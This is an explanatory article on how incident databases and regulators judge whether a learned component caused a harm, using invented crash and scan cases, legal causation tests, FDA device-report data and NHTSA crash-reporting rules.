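# How incident databases decide whether machine learning caused a harm

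## What does it mean to say that a learned component caused a harm?

A learned component is a part of a machine whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Driver-assistance systems, software that reads medical scans and chatbots that can delete files all contain such parts. Each part works alongside conventional software, hardware, data feeds and human users, so the whole product is a hybrid system. When a hybrid system injures someone or destroys something, the event may be recorded in an incident database, a collection of reports of harmful or nearly harmful events kept by a regulator, a research group or volunteers. People consult the database to learn whether the trained model was at fault, but they often cannot tell from the records, partly because "the model caused it" can mean several different things.

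Hybrid systems exist in research and on the market. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a research system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. A trained network detects people in the camera image, and ordinary code decides whether to brake. NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, as an end-to-end AI stack that does the core driving, with a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds guardrails.

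### One crash, step by step

Suppose a car has Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver must supervise at all times. The car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into the road 45 metres ahead. Full braking slows it by 7.5 metres per second every second, so it needs 15 metres to stop. Braking must therefore begin within the first 30 metres, or two seconds, to avoid hitting the pedestrian.

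The camera network, which is the learned component, takes 1.4 seconds to detect the pedestrian, although its specification allows only 0.6. The detection then goes to hand-written planning code, where a rule delays the brake command until several camera frames agree, so that the car does not brake for shadows. The engineers meant this delay to last 0.3 seconds, but here it lasts 1.1. The car starts braking after 2.5 seconds, half a second too late, and hits the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. The driver is looking at a phone. A driver watching the road would have braked after 1.5 seconds.

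Three claims about the network are true of this crash, and reports often merge them. The first is involvement, which means the network was running when the harm occurred. The second is component error, which means its output was wrong or outside its specification, in this case 0.8 seconds late. The third is contribution, which means its output affected whether the car hit the pedestrian, or how hard.

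All three hold here, but with small changes to the case, one can hold without another. If the network detects the pedestrian on time, after 0.6 seconds, but the planning code takes two seconds, the car still crashes with the network running, so there is involvement without component error. If the network is late again but the pedestrian steps out only 12 metres ahead, the car covers that distance in 0.8 seconds. Even if every part had met its specification, the brakes would have come on after 0.9 seconds, so the network's error did not affect whether the car hit the pedestrian or at what speed.

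The same pattern appears in court cases about human drivers. In *Redmon v. Daniel*, a Georgia case summarised by Midpage, a garbage truck ran over a man whom another vehicle had just struck. His widow argued that the truck had been following too closely. The appeals court held that she had not proved causation because, on the evidence, a longer gap would have made no difference.

A learned component can also contribute to a harm without making an error. If the network correctly detects a pedestrian, the car brakes hard and a tailgating van hits the car, the detection made a difference to the harm even though it was correct. Database fields for "AI malfunction" and "AI contributed" therefore hold different information.

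### The but-for test and its hard cases

The usual way to establish contribution is the but-for test, under which a component contributed to a harm if the harm would not have happened had the component behaved correctly. The test comes from law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test for "cause in fact" in Anglo-American courts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of US injury law, also counts conduct as a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The Ninth Circuit's *Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* (2022), a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, tells jurors to apply the test by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes.

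In the invented crash, if the network had been on time, braking would have started after 1.7 seconds and the car would have stopped 4.5 metres short of the pedestrian. The result would have been the same if the planning code had been on time. If the driver had been watching, the car would have stopped 7.5 metres short. The network, the code and the driver therefore all pass the test, because each was necessary for the collision, although none was enough alone to cause it.

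The law accepts that a harm can have more than one but-for cause. The Ninth Circuit gives the example of a collision that happens because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, and it adds that a but-for cause need not be the sole cause or even the primary one. But a database form with a single box for the cause makes whoever fills it in leave out true answers, because "the AI caused this crash" and "the driver caused this crash" are both true. The but-for test also doesn't divide responsibility into shares, such as 40% for the network.

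The test is also too broad. The pedestrian's decision to cross and the car's speed both pass it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that oxygen in the air over England was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, though nobody would list it as a cause. Somebody has to choose which necessary conditions are worth recording, because the test doesn't distinguish between them.

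A worse problem arises when several causes are each sufficient. Suppose the car will reach the pedestrian in 3 seconds, and the network and the planning rule each add 3.5 seconds to the time before braking. If each factor is tested separately, neither software fault passes the but-for test, because repairing one would still leave the other to delay braking until after the impact. The driver's inattention does pass, since a watching driver would have braked in 1.5 seconds, so the driver is the only one of the three to count as a cause.

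In a standard legal example, two fires join and burn down a house, and each was big enough to have done it alone. Courts refuse to conclude that neither fire caused the loss. Section 27 of the Restatement, which the Petrie-Flom Center (2022) quotes, treats each of several such acts as a factual cause. Legal theorists have a more general solution, the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together suffice for the harm but would not suffice without it. The network's delay, the car's speed, the distance and the distracted driver make up such a set. Without the delay, the other conditions do not guarantee a collision, so the network counts as a cause, and so does the planning code by the same reasoning.

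The rule about fires less clearly applies to missed detections. A network's failure to report a pedestrian seems more like an omission than like a fire, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts mostly find no liability when each of several omissions would have been enough to cause the harm.

Describing the harm in more detail sometimes avoids the difficulty. If the network takes 1.9 seconds and the planning rule 1.6, repairing either one still leaves a collision, but at 24 km/h instead of 54. Each fault is therefore a but-for cause of the collision's severity, though not of the collision itself. This is a good reason to count effects on severity as contribution. But if the harm is described in enough detail, almost everything becomes a cause of it.

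All of this assumes that someone knows what would have happened, and in real cases that is often a guess. In the encyclopedia's example, a sailor drowns after someone has destroyed the ship's life preserver, but we don't know whether anyone would have thought to throw it, or thrown it far enough. The same doubt applies to the attentive driver's 1.5 seconds. Aviation uses a looser standard that is better suited to this uncertainty. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the international federation of airline pilots' associations, quotes the definition of a "contributing factor" in the international rules for air accident investigation. The term covers anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. An investigator can list the driver's phone under that heading without proving that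 an attentive driver would have stopped in time. The drawback is that more things will qualify.

### Compared with what?

To say what would have happened without the network's error, one has to put something in the network's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a defect in the meaning of the test, separate from any shortage of evidence: we know that we must remove the act, but what do we replace it with? For the invented crash there are several reasonable candidates, and they disagree. (Suppose that the previous version of the network would have needed 1.6 seconds to detect the pedestrian.)

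| Comparison | Braking begins | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 2.5 s | Hits at 38 km/h |
| Perfect model, instant detection | 1.1 s | Stops 13.5 m short |
| Model that meets its specification | 1.7 s | Stops 4.5 m short |
| Previous version of the model | 2.7 s | Hits at 45 km/h |
| Competent human driving | 1.5 s | Stops 7.5 m short |
| No automation, same driver on the phone | Never | Hits at 54 km/h |

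The network contributed to the collision if it is compared with a perfect model or a competent human. It made the collision milder than its predecessor would have, and milder still compared with no automation. But the comparison with no automation depends on a guess about the driver, who might never have picked up the phone if the software hadn't been steering.

The comparison with a competent human is now part of vehicle regulation. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, software that does the whole driving task within set conditions. The rules require such a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, includes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which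 crashes a human could have prevented. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in front of a volunteer driver. They reconstructed each event and replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's.

One model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three events that the humans had escaped. It allows 1.15 seconds for perception and reaction, and brakes only when a collision is less than two seconds away. The other model generally braked much earlier than the humans, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. The three crashes are weaker evidence against the first model than they seem, because near-crashes are by definition events that a human escaped. The difference between the models is harder to dismiss,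 since the same crash could count as preventable under one official driver model and unpreventable under the other.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build the choice of comparison into a formal definition. They give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and set a default utility. An action harms a person if it causes an outcome below the default and some alternative action is linked to a better one. In their example, an automated car detects a stationary vehicle ahead, eight seconds before it would crash. The driver, Bob, would normally be given ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence instead and injures him. Suppose the utility is 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle. With a default of 1, the car harmed Bob. The manufacturer can answer that its software had only two options and took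 the better one, so this was not what the paper calls strict harm. Bob can reply that the car could also have alerted him, and that he would have swerved clear. If he would have, the harm was strict. The two sides disagree about which alternatives to count, and the definition is not meant to settle that.

The same question arises in medicine. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that reads brain scans better than doctors overall but misses one operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with what a human reader would have found, while the hospital compares it with what its policy of using the better system could have delivered. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which offers a rival formal definition, also leaves the comparison to whoever asks the question, because no single default suits every situation. Investigators who replay a crash with one component swapped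 for another have to choose the comparison openly, whereas someone ticking a box marked "caused by AI" does not.

### Cause and blame

Identifying the cause of a harm does not settle who is responsible for it. A camera network cannot be punished, so any blame or liability falls on the people and companies that trained, specified or released it, or were supposed to supervise it. Whether they are responsible depends on further matters such as duty, foresight and what the law requires. In the hypothetical crash, the pedestrian's step into the road was a but-for cause, yet the pedestrian may have been entirely blameless.

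Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, inspectors try to determine what caused an incident, not to establish blame or liability. Their reports may include findings from which a reader could infer blame, but must not express an opinion on it.

Readers may not respect the separation. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, argues that the media often read only the "causes" paragraph of an air accident report, and that the word always implies blame. It wants the term replaced with "contributing factors", as Australia and several other countries have already done. The federation has an interest here, since pilots are among those who tend to be blamed, but its concern has some experimental support. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI both intended a harm, participants assigned more causal responsibility to the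 human, even when the human was further back in the chain of events. Those scenarios involved deliberate wrongdoing, which is quite different from a system's slow detection in traffic, but the same tendency may partly explain database labels such as "driver inattention".

### Reports, database entries and investigations

Judgements about cause reach the public in three kinds of record. A report is a filing by someone connected with the event, such as a manufacturer, a hospital or a driver, often before anyone has examined the logs. A database entry, produced by an editor, a volunteer or a regulator's form, reduces one or more reports or news stories to a date, a product, a type of harm and perhaps a label for the cause. An investigation is an inquiry by people with the time and access to work out what happened. British inspectors, for instance, can demand information, search premises (normally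 with a warrant) and examine or seize what they find. For the invented crash, the report might record only that driver assistance was on when the car struck a pedestrian, which establishes involvement. An editor might file the event under "AI failure" on that basis. Probably only an investigation would reveal the network's 1.4 seconds and the planning code's 1.1.

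## Do medical device reports show whether the algorithm was at fault?

Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, usually don't show whether the algorithm was at fault. They can show that a device with a learned component was in use when a patient was harmed, and that somebody suspected the device, but they rarely show which part of it went wrong. The reporting form has no box for recording this, the nearest code covers both trained models and ordinary programs, and often only the company that sells the device has examined it.

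An invented case shows where the information gets lost. A hospital uses software that reads head scans and moves those with suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's queue. The scanner sends a patient's images with several slices missing, including the ones that show a bleed. Ordinary code should reject an incomplete scan, but it lets this one through. The network, the learned component, finds no bleed in the slices it receives. The radiologist trusts the queue and reaches the scan four hours late, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. The scanner's error and the ordinary code's failure to reject the scan are both but-for causes of the harm, and so, arguably, is the radiologist's trust in the queue. The network's answer also made a difference, although it was correct for the images it received.

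### Who has to report, and how sure they must be

FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the search page for the public collection of reports, summarises the reporting duties in Part 803 of the FDA's regulations. A manufacturer must file a report once it has information that "reasonably suggests" one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Importers have separate duties, and doctors, patients and consumers may report voluntarily.

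Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers normally have 30 days to report an event, or five if it calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. They also note that user error can make an event reportable, just as a malfunction, bad design or poor labelling can. A valid report may therefore describe a device that worked as it should.

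In the invented case, the hospital must file a report once it has reason to think that the software may have played a part in the delay, even if it doesn't know how. Because the rule says "may" before "caused or contributed", it requires only a suspicion, not a finding that the but-for test is met, and the suspicion concerns the device as a whole. This is sensible for an early warning system, since a regulator that waited for proof would hear about problems late. But it also means that a report doesn't establish cause. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* quotes the rule that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its staff caused or contributed to the event, and the company remains free to deny it.

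The FDA receives over two million medical device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files* download page. One event can produce four records if the hospital, the distributor, the manufacturer and a member of the public all report it. The FDA warns that nobody can determine the cause of an event from this system alone, partly because reports contain inaccuracies and no one has verified that the device caused the event.

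### What the form can record

A manufacturer's report classifies the event as a death, injury, malfunction or other, but this classification doesn't identify the cause. A missed bleed that injured a patient would be classified as an injury whether the algorithm, the scanner or the radiologist was at fault.

Even a report filed as a death does not necessarily mean that the device contributed to it. The FDA wants reporters to use that type only if they believe the device was, or may have been, a factor. Babic and colleagues found two deaths among 943 reports about AI devices, both involving users of a home blood glucose monitor. One death later turned out to be unrelated to the monitor, and nothing indicated that the monitor had played any part in the other.

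Problem codes come closer to the question of cause. The person filing picks one or more codes to describe what went wrong with the device. The FDA's codes correspond to an international list from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which Annex A covers device problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, use its 27 top-level categories, numbered A01 to A27. Several of them would suit the missed bleed:

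| Code | Category | Why a reporter might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| A09 | Output | The software reported no bleed when there was one |
| A11 | Computer software | The check for incomplete scans failed |
| A13 | Communication | The scanner's images did not arrive whole |
| A23 | Usage | The radiologist relied on the queue |
| A24 | No identified device or use problem | The maker finds that the network worked as designed |
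| A26 | Insufficient information | Nobody kept the images |

A careful reporter could choose several of these codes, but they don't record which problem came first or mattered most. Ren and colleagues describe A11, the category nearest to a code for AI, as covering "written programs or AI systems", so a reader can't use it to separate the network from the code around it.

The FDA's file of problem codes has 885 entries, so reporters can be more specific than the 27 categories allow, but they mostly describe symptoms. openFDA, the agency's public data service, counts how often each term appears in reports about all kinds of devices received between late April and late August 2026. "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" appears about 157,000 times, "Computer Software Problem" about 12,000 times and "Use of Device Problem" about 7,000 times. None of the 40 most common terms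 mentions AI, machine learning or a model. A reporter would most naturally file a neural network's wrong answer under the first of those terms, which also covers wrong answers from devices with no learned component.

Many reports don't identify a problem. In the same four months, the term for an adverse event without an identified device or use problem appears about 73,000 times, and the one for insufficient information about 18,000 times. This information is missing more often from summary reports, in which the FDA allows a company to describe many events in one filing. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* of summary reports that companies filed under exemptions the FDA never made public. In 57% of them, the event had no identified device or use problem, and 38% used the code for insufficient information.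 Those figures cover medical devices in general, but most AI devices (552 of 903, by Ren and colleagues' count) are eligible for a separate summary scheme for malfunctions.

No field identifies AI or a learned component, either. The FDA lists 82 fields in its main download file and 48 in the file about devices. These include the expiry date, the lot number and whether someone reused a single-use product, but there is no field set aside for the software version, the input a model received or the log of what it did. This is partly because of the system's age. Babic and colleagues point out that it was developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants, which a company can ask to have returned for examination if they are faulty.

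To find reports about AI, researchers have to match product names, product codes or authorisation numbers against a separate list of AI devices. A match establishes that the product contains a learned component, but not that the component was relevant to the event. The list that Babic and colleagues used includes the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff watch patients' vital signs remotely. In both reports about the platform, emergency alerts failed to reach the people who should have received them. Someone could have died, but the fault may well have been in ordinary message delivery. Ong and colleagues (2026) found that most regulators' databases do not tag AI devices, so other countries' records have the same gap.

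### The manufacturer's finding

The best evidence about cause in a MAUDE record is often a few sentences of free text from the manufacturer. The public files show whether the company evaluated the device, but they contain no coded conclusion about the cause, so readers have to look for one in the narrative. The manufacturer knows the product best, but it also has the most to lose from a finding that the device was at fault.

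A report about HeartFlow described by Babic and colleagues shows how much can depend on this text. HeartFlow's product estimates from a CT scan how well blood flows through the arteries of the heart. A deep learning model traces the arteries in the image, and a physics simulation then calculates pressure and flow from their shape. In January 2019 a hospital patient's analysis came back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, a further CT scan showed that the first result was a false negative, and doctors sent the patient for urgent cardiac catheterisation. The report's event type was injury. HeartFlow investigated and concluded that a human analyst had made a mistake and that the software was not at fault.

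Babic and colleagues seem too quick to reject the label "injury" on the grounds that the device did not cause the harm. Part 803 covers user error, and it is meant to capture events like a false negative that delays treatment. Whether the device was at fault also depends on what counts as part of the device. If the hospital was buying a finished analysis that included the analyst's work, the product failed even though the software did not.

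The analyst's mistake doesn't rule out an error by the learned component either. If the analyst's job was to check and correct the model's tracing of the arteries, the model could have traced them wrongly and the analyst could have missed it. The model and the analyst would then both pass the but-for test, and "analyst's mistake" would still be a true description. To find out whether this happened, an investigator would want the tracing from before and after the analyst worked on it, but the FDA's form has no field for either.

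Another common finding is that the software worked as designed and the user made an error. This addresses component error, because it compares the output with the specification, but it leaves open whether the specification was good enough and whether a better design would have prevented the harm. In one MAUDE report, a surgeon using a computer-guided system placed a screw that broke through the side of a patient's vertebra, and the finding was that the system had been working within its specifications.

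Sometimes the company can't reach a finding. Babic and colleagues quote a report from DarioHealth, which makes the glucose monitor involved in the two deaths above, in which the user refused to troubleshoot with the company. In another DarioHealth report, the user never replied to repeated messages. Other reports have a clear finding that contradicts the event type. One user had put an expired cartridge of test strips in the monitor, yet the event is on file as a malfunction. Anyone who counts event types without reading the text will count it as a failure of an AI device.

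### The move from MAUDE to AEMS

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace seven databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. At launch it covered drugs, biologics, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. The agency planned to add device reports and retire MAUDE by the end of May.

It is doubtful that this happened on time. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), an industry guide from early June, describes the device data as already moved. But in late July the FDA still stated on its download page that MAUDE's data "will become available" in AEMS during 2026, and its MAUDE search page was still up with no notice of a replacement. The FDA's own pages are better evidence than the guide, so the transfer should count as planned but unconfirmed as of late July.

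The new platform, AEMS, mainly changes how people access the reports. MAUDE adds reports once a month, its search covers ten years, and a search returns at most 500 results. AEMS publishes reports in real time, and the law firm Morgan Lewis expects AEMS device data to reach back to 1986 (*Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026). Boldrick and Fitzgerald explain that AEMS is the FDA's drug report database under a new name, with other products added (*A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring*, 2026).

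None of this helps much with attribution. Chen notes that the duties under Part 803 are unchanged, and the FDA did not announce a field for AI devices when it launched the platform. Faster publication could even make first impressions less reliable, because the public may see a report weeks before the manufacturer finishes its investigation. In the HeartFlow case, it was the investigation that pointed to the analyst.

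### What happens when researchers reread the files

The report fields don't show whether the algorithm was at fault, so several groups of researchers have reexamined the reports and reached very different figures.

The oldest set covers January 2015 to October 2021. A search of MAUDE for 508 products that earlier lists described as AI found 266 events. These involved 25 devices whose approval documents or marketing confirmed that they used machine learning. Each event was coded with one cause, either the root cause the reporter gave or, if the reporter gave none, the most important factor leading up to the event. Under this rule, algorithm errors account for 25 events (about 9%), problems with the way people used the device for 18 (7%), and problems with data input for 218 (82%).

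In 203 of the 218 events that make up the 82%, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical faults and other breakdowns. Scanner arms moved on their own, parts came loose, and scans stopped halfway. Only 15 events involved flawed data, such as images with artefacts or cut-off edges, so the 82% does not show how often models failed because of bad data. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 events (69%), and its breakdowns make up much of the figures.

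The "algorithm errors" may not all come from learned components either. They include errors in HeartFlow's type of product, where either the learned tracing or the physics simulation could produce a wrong blood-flow figure. The reports don't show which algorithm in the chain went wrong.

Handley and colleagues (2024) asked a looser question about 429 reports, which was whether each was potentially related to AI. They judged that 25.2% were and that 40.3% were unlikely to be. The remaining 34.5% did not contain enough information to decide. That last figure is probably the most useful, because the reviewers read the narratives with exactly this question in mind and still could not answer it for about a third of the reports.

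Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to devices on the FDA's AI list. They examined how complete the records were and read some of the narratives closely, but did not calculate what share of the reports involved algorithm error. DarioHealth's glucose monitor and a bioMérieux laboratory system accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The bioMérieux system identifies microbes by comparing their mass spectra, a kind of chemical fingerprint, with a library of known spectra. Most reports about it describe misidentified microbes, and many of those errors seem to come from limits in the library. If a microbe's spectrum is missing from the library, the fault may lie in a reference table that people compiled rather than in anything the system learned.

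All 943 reports lack the event's location, 32% lack its date, and 30% lack the reporter's occupation. The paper gives 73% as the share that don't show whether the reporter was a health professional, but its counts work out to 65%. For medical devices in general, it gives missing rates of 90% for location, 22% for date, 13% for occupation and 43% for professional status.

The difference is weaker evidence than it appears for Babic and colleagues' view that the system serves AI devices especially badly. Almost all device reports lack a location, whether or not AI is involved. Two products also supply most of the AI reports, so the difference may have more to do with the people who use a home glucose monitor than with learned components. The missing information still matters, because a model can do well in one hospital or group of patients and badly in another.

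The most recent of these studies, by Ren and colleagues, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They combined each device's problem codes from MAUDE with field safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective actions, from regulators in 18 countries. Two investigators coded the notices independently and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Trained readers can therefore apply the categories consistently, but they can still agree on the wrong cause if the notice itself is wrong.

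Software problems (A11) were recorded for 38 devices, 11 of which were recalled. Usage problems (A23) were recorded for 31 devices, 12 of which were recalled. In the statistical model, devices with a recorded usage problem had a recall hazard about 3.3 times as high as devices without one, meaning they were about that much more likely to be recalled at any given moment. The 95% interval, 0.97 to 10.71, narrowly includes 1, so the data are still compatible with no difference. Insufficient information (A26) had a similar hazard ratio, 3.09, and a similarly wide interval.

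Ren and colleagues write that use-related problems "most often triggered recalls", but their data don't show that the problems caused the recalls. The codes show only that a device had a usage problem on record and that the company recalled it. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no report or notice in either source, so there are no problem codes for about half of the recalls. Products that combine software with hardware made up 29 of the 43 and had a recall rate of 12%, compared with 2% for standalone software. It would be useful to know how many of their recalls concerned the hardware.

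### Why the shares disagree

| Records | Unit | How the study treats cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 266 events, 2015–2021 | Event | One main cause each | Data input 82%, algorithm error 9%, use 7% |
| Handley and colleagues, 429 reports | Report | Potential link to AI | Potential 25.2%, unlikely 40.3%, undeterminable 34.5% |
| Babic and colleagues, 943 reports | Report | Event type as filed, with some narratives read closely | Malfunction 91%, injury 9%, death 0.2% |
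| Ren and colleagues, 903 devices | Device | Any problem code on record | Software problem for 38 devices, usage problem for 31 |

Much of the disagreement arises because people ask different questions about the same report, so they could classify it differently and all have read it correctly. In the case of the missed bleed, someone assigning one cause per event would probably call it a data input problem, because the missing slices came first. Someone looking for a potential link to AI would find one, since the network's answer delayed the diagnosis. In a count like Ren's, the device would get both the output and software codes if the manufacturer filed the report under both. Someone who counted only the reports that mention AI or an algorithm might leave it out, because the nurse or risk manager who wrote it may not have known which part of the product was trained.

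The choice of devices matters at least as much. If none of the mammography machine's 184 events was an algorithm error, leaving that machine out and keeping the other 24 devices raises the share of algorithm errors from 9% to about 30% (25 of the remaining 82). A different product dominates each collection, partly because researchers disagree about which devices to include. Blood glucose meters were common in the search that produced the 266 events, but the researchers excluded them because their approval documents showed no sign of machine learning. In Babic and colleagues' collection, a glucose monitor accounts for 275 of the 943 reports.

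So it would be a mistake to quote 9% or 25% as the share of AI device failures that are the algorithm's fault. The first set of figures stops in 2021, Babic's in 2023 and Ren's in August 2024, so we can learn little from them about the devices hospitals have bought since.

Only 18 of the 266 events were use problems, but 10 of those involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems. Harm was therefore 4.2 times as likely in the reported use problems, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 7. The reporting rules may account for a good part of this difference. A manufacturer has to report a harmless malfunction if it could be dangerous next time. When a user makes a harmless mistake with a working device, there is usually no malfunction to report, and the event may never reach the FDA. The use problems in MAUDE are therefore likely to be the ones that went badly, so the ratio can't show how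 dangerous user errors are in general.

The label "use problem" can also hide a contribution from the software. Five of the 18 use problems involved a consumer heart monitor that records the heart's electrical activity and checks for irregular rhythms. In each case, the device reported a normal rhythm while the user was having a heart attack. The manufacturer attributed the events to use error because the monitor cannot detect heart attacks and is labelled accordingly. It also pointed out that the rhythm can be normal during a heart attack, so the algorithm may have been right every time. But one user, who had a completely blocked artery, put off going to hospital because of the reading. If he would have gone sooner without the reading, it contributed to the harm even if it was correct.

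## What do vehicle crash reports say about the driving software?

Crash reports in the United States show whether driving software was on around the time of a crash, but rarely whether it did anything wrong. Medical device reports provide even less information. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, collects the crash reports under an order written for automated vehicles, so researchers don't have to match product names against a separate list to find the relevant cases. The order is meant to alert the agency to crashes that deserve a closer look, and companies can comply without working out the cause.

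NHTSA had little information about crashes involving automation before it issued the order in 2021. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the older "early warning" rules cover a limited set of crashes with deaths or injuries. Manufacturers report these crashes quarterly, and only after someone has made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports don't identify which vehicles have automation.

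### Who reports, and which crashes count

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since June 2025. It applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 as of May 2026. They include carmakers such as Ford and BMW, suppliers such as Bosch and NVIDIA, and companies that operate vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). The order does not require car owners to report crashes.

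A crash counts if it happens on a public road in the United States and the ADS or Level 2 driver assistance was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The crash must involve a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's own vehicle need not have touched anything if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's collision. Contribution is therefore one way for a crash to qualify under the order.

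Companies have five calendar days to report the more serious crashes, in which anyone involved dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For an ADS, a crash also qualifies if any vehicle involved needs towing.

A company must include a less serious ADS crash in a monthly report, due on the 15th of the following month, if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. If it expects less damage, it must report the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. Companies don't have to file monthly reports for Level 2 systems. A company that fails to report faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

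The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from the vehicle's own data, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report the crash even if it has not verified the facts. As with reports to the FDA, a company that files a report does not admit anything about the cause.

The 30-second window is long enough for a car at 108 km/h to travel 900 metres. A driver could switch off Level 2 assistance, drive by hand for 25 seconds and then crash, and the manufacturer would still have to report it as a crash with the system engaged. The same applies if the driver tried to switch the system on and it did not turn on. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defends the window as a way to allow for the handoff between automated and manual control and for "mode confusion". A driver who wrongly believes that the car is steering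 itself may crash because of a system that is off, so the agency has a good reason to collect these cases. But "engaged" in these records does not necessarily mean that the system was running when the harm occurred.

### A robotaxi at a red light

Suppose a robotaxi has been waiting at a red light for 20 seconds when a van, whose driver is looking at a phone, runs into the back of it. The van's air bag deploys, so the robotaxi's operator has five days to file a report. It will show that the ADS was engaged, the robotaxi was stopped and the damage was at the rear. The software worked correctly, but the crash still adds one to the number of crashes with an ADS engaged.

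Now suppose there was no red light. The robotaxi's camera network mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, the car braked to a halt on an open road, and the van hit it two seconds later. This time the network made an error, and both its output and the van driver's inattention pass the but-for test. The operator could still truthfully report the robotaxi as stopped, and the damage would be in the same place. Unless the operator explains the braking in the written narrative, the two records could look the same.

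The form is detailed about almost everything else. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* (2025), which covers the previous version of the order, lists fields for the weather, lighting, speed limit and road surface, whether the crash was in a work zone, what the vehicle hit and which parts of the other vehicle it touched. The injury field records the highest severity "alleged". The automation field has three possible values: ADS, ADAS (driver assistance) and "Unknown, see Narrative". A version number can identify the software release in use, but a release contains both learned components and ordinary code.

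NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the order's main web page, lists the contents of the agency's current data files, which include no entry for cause or fault. In the invented crash with the late camera network and the slow planning code, the manufacturer would have to report that a car with Level 2 assistance engaged had struck a pedestrian, but it could fill in every box without mentioning either delay.

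Most reports also stay as the company first wrote them, so the public record of most crashes is what the company knew or had heard within a few days. The company has to update a five-day report if it receives materially new information about certain fields, including the narrative, but it doesn't have to look for any. NHTSA expects updates to about 9% of Level 2 reports and 4% of five-day ADS reports.

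### What changed in June 2025

The third amendment gave companies more time and reduced the number of crashes they must report.

| Type of crash | Previous version | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport or vulnerable road user | One day, then an update within ten days | Five days, with updates only for new information |
| Air bag deployment, nothing above | Five days | Five days |
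| Tow-away only, ADS | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away only, Level 2 | Five days | No report |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly, whatever the damage | Monthly, if over $1,000 or if the ADS vehicle crashed alone or struck something |

The agency also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information, and dropped the monthly filings in which companies confirmed they had nothing to report. In its supporting statement, NHTSA explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often followed up several days later. Duplicate reports had added little and sometimes caused confusion.

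NHTSA set the $1,000 threshold partly to filter out many of the minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary one. If the van only scratches the robotaxi's bumper, the operator may now not have to file a report. But the threshold applies whether the robotaxi stopped for a red light or for a shadow, so it also removes some minor crashes to which the software contributed. The agency accepts that automation can contribute to a crash while the vehicle is stationary, and it relies on complaints, news stories and reports of more serious crashes to reveal such cases.

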